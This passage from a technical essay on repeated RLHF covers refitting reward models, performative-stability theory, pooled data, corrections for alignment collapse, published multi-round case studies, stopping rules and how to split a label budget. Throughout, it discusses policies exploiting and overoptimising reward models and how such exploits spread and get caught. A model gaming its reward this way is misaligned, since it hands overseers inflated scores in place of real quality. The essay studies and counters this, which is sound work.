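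This is consistent with the gains that Ackermann and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues, got from moving the reference. The drift builds up over many rounds, and a few updates may capture most of the benefit before the drift does harm. A team that moves the reference should watch its policy's entropy.

### Whether retraining ever settles

Repeated retraining is a general problem in machine learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data on which the next model will train. It calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its own predictions would return the same model.

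For a reward model with parameters φ, let D(φ) be the pairs written by a policy trained against it. The reward model is stable if

φ = argmin over φ′ of the average loss of φ′ on D(φ)

so no other reward model would fit those pairs better. Wolf and colleagues point out that such a reward model would not be overoptimised in the usual sense, since it would still be the best available one for its own policy's responses.

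Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under conditions on three quantities:

- The gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The loss curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least γ.
- The data move by at most ε per unit of change in the parameters, measured by the average distance that samples have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

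If two reward models differ by a distance s, their data differ by at most εs. That changes the gradient at any point by at most βεs. Because the loss curves with strength γ, its lowest point can then move by at most

(εβ / γ) · s

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together. If it is 0.5, a distance of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge. Wolf and colleagues discuss the need for a limit on sensitivity but do not mention that ε also has to be smaller than γ/β.

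Policy optimisation makes ε very large. If the SFT model writes A and B equally often, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength τ writes A with probability σ(lead of A / τ), where the lead is A's reward minus B's. When a refit changes that lead from 0.001 to −0.001, the probability of A stays close to 50 per cent with τ = 1. With τ = 0.0001, the penalty used in the four-round experiment, it drops from 99.995 to 0.005 per cent. PPO stops well short of the ideal policy, which makes the change smaller, but a tiny change in the reward model can still lead to very different responses. The loss of a neural network also does not curve upwards everywhere. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for RLHF, although retraining may still work.

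Stability would also be a poor goal on its own. If a policy always writes the same response to a prompt, the two responses in each new pair are identical, and every reward model has a loss of log 2 on that pair. Training on these pairs therefore provides no gradient to correct the reward model, however bad the response is.

### Why pooling may steady the loop

A small example adapted from performative prediction suggests why pooled data helps. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is 0.5 or less, and 0 if it is higher. Starting from 0, a model that retrains on the newest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A model trained by squared error on all outcomes so far predicts their average, and its predictions run

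0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, …

They close in on 0.5, which is also the best possible prediction.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a more general result that places no limit on how strongly the data respond to the deployed model. It covers learning methods that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. If a team kept every model such a method produced and used one at random, the mixture would be approximately stable. For some common losses, training on all past data is one of these methods. The guarantee applies to the mixture, not the final model, and improves with the number of rounds. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), earlier algorithms of this kind can need many deployments, while an RLHF team can manage only a few. The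 theory is therefore a reason to expect pooling to help, but it doesn't establish how many rounds are enough.

RLHF also has an advantage over the bank, because a reward model changes which responses annotators see but not which of two given responses they prefer. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that retraining tends to find factors in the outcomes that do not depend on the model, even where the model strongly influences those outcomes. Annotators' preference between two given responses is such a factor. A reward model that was flexible enough to reproduce these preferences, and was trained on enough varied data, would not need to change from one policy to the next.

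### When retraining reinforces errors

A reward model that is too small cannot correct every error at once, and fixing its scores for one kind of response can make them worse for another. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the loop can then move away from good behaviour. In its simulation, the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small network refitted on the 50 most recent samples. The policy approached the best point, then drifted away from it. Giving the reward model more capacity substantially improved the ordinary loop, which fits Wolf and colleagues' better results with 160 million parameters.

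Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to policy training that treats the reward model as fixed. A policy that took the next refit into account would also consider how its responses change the reward model. They add this effect to the reward, using the influence functions described earlier. With squared error and a first-order approximation, the added term is

−γ · ( r(x, y) − true quality ) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

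where γ now sets the strength of the correction. It lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises the reward of underrated ones, most strongly where the score is easiest to change.

A response's true quality is unknown, but comparing its scores from two successive reward models gives some evidence of it. If the latest refit lowered the score, the earlier model probably overrated the response, and the new one may still overrate it. The correction is then proportional to the change in score. With a weight of 2, a response whose score fell from 3.0 to 2.4 would get a corrected score of 2.4 + 2 × (−0.6) = 1.2.

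They tested a version for preference pairs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, with a reward model in which only the last layer was trainable. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary loop's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the true preferences to compute the correction won by 440 to 256, but no developer has true preferences for every response. The practical version's advantage is modest, and the paper calls these experiments a proof of concept. Still, saving the previous reward model is easy, and responses whose scores dropped sharply in a refit are good candidates for the next round of labelling.

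### Larger systems and selected samples

Wolf and colleagues used small models and simulated labels, and they used the same gold model to produce the labels and measure the results. They also labelled every prompt they sampled, so their experiment gives no evidence on whether selecting by uncertainty or influence would yield better samples for each round.

Asghari and colleagues ran a periodic version of RLHF at a larger scale, with a 9-billion-parameter policy. It uses the same settings that worked best in the four-round experiment, pooling all labels and restarting both models each round. They report that this kind of loop improves on a single round, and that shorter rounds help more but require training new models more often, which their online system avoids.

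*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the longest published record of repeating the loop. It describes 15 generations of a Meta chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed with human annotators and 70-billion-parameter reward models. Seven of the eight generations tested on the public increased engagement in week-long trials. During the project, the share of instructions the model followed rose from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent. The team used one reward model for reinforcement learning. To compare finished policies, it added a second that takes a pair of responses as input, so an exploit had to work on both models.

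Nie and colleagues selected what to label mainly for variety. They removed near-duplicate prompts, limited each character to 3 per cent of conversations, and filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score responses by those features. Their results show that the loop can run for many generations with real annotators, but it is unclear how much refitting the reward model contributed, because supervised data and other parts of training also changed, and engagement is an imperfect proxy for quality.

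*Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on an agent that operates computers, also restarts supervised training from the same checkpoint in every round, for the same reason of passing on improvements through data rather than accumulated drift. To select tasks for reinforcement learning, the team runs each one eight times and keeps those the agent completes in at least one run but not all. The tasks have checkable outcomes, so no reward model needs refitting.

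*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares its own method with a baseline that repeatedly selects samples by uncertainty. In each round, the baseline collects up to 200 examples of the current policy's behaviour, adds examples from a trusted policy, and labels the pairs on which an ensemble's predicted preferences vary most. It then updates the ensemble on all the preferences so far. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of informed and random selection that measures gold reward throughout several full rounds.

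Another option is to pair responses from successive policies. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates its reward model on comparisons between the new policy's responses and the previous policy's, so the data reflect changes in the policy. But if a method assumed that the newer response was better, the reward model would learn to favour an overoptimised policy's exploits. Human labels avoid this problem.

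### A procedure with stopping rules

No study has tested rules for when to stop repeating the loop. The evidence above suggests the following procedure for a team with a limited number of human labels.

1. Reserve test prompts that never enter training.
2. Draw new pairs from the last round's policy, some at random and some by the ensemble's disagreement about the preference.
3. Label them. Before refitting, check how often the current reward model agrees with the labels on the random pairs.
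4. Pool all the data and refit the reward model from scratch.
5. Restart the policy from the SFT model and save checkpoints during training.
6. Choose a checkpoint by human comparisons, then compare it with the best policy from earlier rounds on different prompts.

The check in step 3 needs no extra labels because the reward model has not yet trained on the new pairs. If the model already agrees with annotators about as often as they agree with one another, refitting it would correct little, and the team can stop.

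Within a round, choosing which checkpoint to keep serves as early stopping. In their offline version, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy after every 160 batches, kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, and measured its final quality on another 1,000. Separate prompts matter because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Human annotators could compare three or four checkpoints spread across the run.

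The checkpoint released to users can differ from the one used to generate the next pairs. Samples from a later checkpoint, past the peak, show more clearly which outputs the reward model scores too highly. Wolf and colleagues sampled their new pairs from policies at the end of training, and labelling those pairs made the next reward model more robust.

The simplest rule is to stop when a round's new policy no longer beats the best earlier one. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 points, so 55 per cent is reasonable evidence of progress but 51 per cent is not. If the new policy is clearly worse, the team should keep the earlier one and avoid training further from the new one.

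The loop should continue past a flat win rate if a known fault remains. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports five rounds with pooled data and restarts on a 7-billion-parameter policy. These curbed an amplified bias only in the fourth and fifth rounds, and they lowered the win rate. Three rounds is therefore a sensible starting point, but not a general limit.

### Spending 4,000 labels

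A team with 4,000 labels could use them all on pairs from the SFT model and train one policy, or use 1,000 in each of four rounds. Wolf and colleagues did not run the single large round, so their experiment does not show which is better.

The single round gives the first reward model four times as much data. Under the square-root law that Aouad and colleagues proposed, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain in gold reward by only about 10 per cent. That law may be too pessimistic for such small datasets, where reward models can perform close to chance.

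Several rounds are better than one at catching exploits that are rare at first. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the SFT model's responses contain an exploit, and the share grows during training. A pair of responses can directly teach the reward model about the exploit only if exactly one of them contains it.

| Source of pairs | Responses with the exploit | Labels | Pairs with exactly one such response |
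|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.1% | 4,000 | 8 |
| Policy during its rise | 30% | 1,000 | 420 |
| Policy after collapse | 98% | 1,000 | 39 |
| Collapsed policy against SFT model | 98% and 0.1% | 1,000 | 979 |

A quarter of the labels yields about 50 times as many useful pairs if they come from a policy that has partly adopted the exploit. If the policy has adopted it almost completely, both responses in most pairs contain the exploit. Pairing the policy's responses with those of the SFT model solves that problem, but the two policies differ in many ways. If the newer response is better overall, annotators may prefer it despite the exploit, which trains the reward model to give higher scores to both the exploit and the improvements. Mixing the two kinds of pair is safer than using either alone.

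An equal split also leaves the first reward model with very little data and sets nothing aside for testing. A more practical plan makes the first round larger and reserves part of the same budget for the stopping rule.

| Use of labels | One round | Four equal rounds | Three rounds with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, round 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Training, round 2 | | 1,000 | 800 |
| Test of policy 2 against policy 1 | | | 400 |
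| Training, round 3 | | 1,000 | 800 |
| Test of policy 3 against the best so far | | | 400 |
| Training, round 4 | | 1,000 | |

If the second policy fails its test and no known fault remains, the team stops, leaving 1,200 labels unused. If the policy wins 58 per cent of the comparisons, the third round is worth running. Each later round could use 800 new pairs, with 400 selected by uncertainty and 400 chosen at random to give an unbiased check on the reward model.

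The extra rounds also take more computation. Four rounds require four policy runs instead of one, and with pooled data the reward models process 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 pairs per epoch, compared with 4,000 for a single round. With models as small as Wolf and colleagues', a round takes about nine GPU-hours, which costs little compared with 1,000 careful human judgements. For a very large policy, the training runs may cost more than the labels, and a team may prefer fewer rounds with more labels in each.
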